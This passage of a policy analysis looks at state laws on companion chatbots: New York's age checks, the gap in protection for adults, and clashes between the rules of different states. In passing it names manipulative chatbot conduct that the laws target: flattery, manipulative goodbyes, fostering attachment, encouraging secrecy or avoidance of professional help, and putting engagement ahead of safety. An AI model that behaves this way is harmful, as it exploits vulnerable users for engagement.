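To identify children, a company has to check adults' ages too. Someone who wants to talk to a chatbot about an illness or an affair might first have to show their passport or face. A verified identity would make the chat logs more useful to a thief or an investigator.

New York's deletion rule reduces this risk, but outsiders can't easily confirm that a company has deleted anything. New York also guarantees an alternative to government ID, but the alternative only has to avoid ID or preserve anonymity, not both, so a company could meet the requirement with a face scan. A better method would use an outside service that confirms only that the user is over 18, without identifying the user to the chatbot company or learning which chatbot they want to use. The attorney general could encourage this in her rules.

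Age checks also make mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 million adults and 500,000 minors in New York take a face scan that misclassifies 2% of each group. The scan would put 100,000 adults in the children's version until they proved their age another way, and 10,000 minors in the adult version.

Adults can avoid the check by accepting the restricted chatbot. That may be fine for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but the choice is worse for people who want a companion and have good reason to stay anonymous.

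### Protection that stops at eighteen

S9051B does not stop a company from giving a verified adult any of the twelve features, including encouragement to avoid professional help, though other laws still apply, such as the ban on child sexual abuse material. But the experiments on manipulative goodbyes, flattery and attachment all tested adults, and some adults, such as a bereaved pensioner, may be more vulnerable than a confident 17-year-old with many friends.

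Lawmakers have some reason to limit the ban to users under 18. Adults are generally free to choose things that may be bad for them, and some find comfort in a companion that remembers their troubles. A ban that also covered adults would be harder to defend under the First Amendment. But these reasons support letting chatbots express opinions and remember what users tell them much more than they support letting chatbots encourage secrecy or put engagement ahead of safety rules, which few adults would knowingly choose.

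Washington's ban on chatbots claiming to be human protects all users, and the eight states suing OpenAI rely on consumer laws that cover adults. In July 2026, Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced the People-First Chatbot Act, which is based on EPIC's model law and meant to make chatbots "safer for everyone", according to EPIC (2026).

### Conflicting state rules

Companies complain that they will have to follow a different law in every state. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, compared the fears behind these laws to earlier fears about television and video games. Unlike television, companion chatbots respond to each child, but the complaint about the cost of following different state laws is reasonable, especially for small firms.

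A company can often solve the problem by following the strictest rule everywhere. For example, every state accepts a clear notice that the chatbot is an AI, so one design can satisfy all of them.

This doesn't work for memory. Oregon requires further help for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has referred them to a crisis service. A chatbot may need to remember earlier conversations to recognise this over several days, but New York forbids it to use such memories with minors. A company could therefore have to let its chatbot use memories of a teenager's crisis in Oregon but not in New York.

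A federal law could settle such conflicts, but if it replaced the state laws and required little more than notices and breaks, children in New York would lose most of their new protection.
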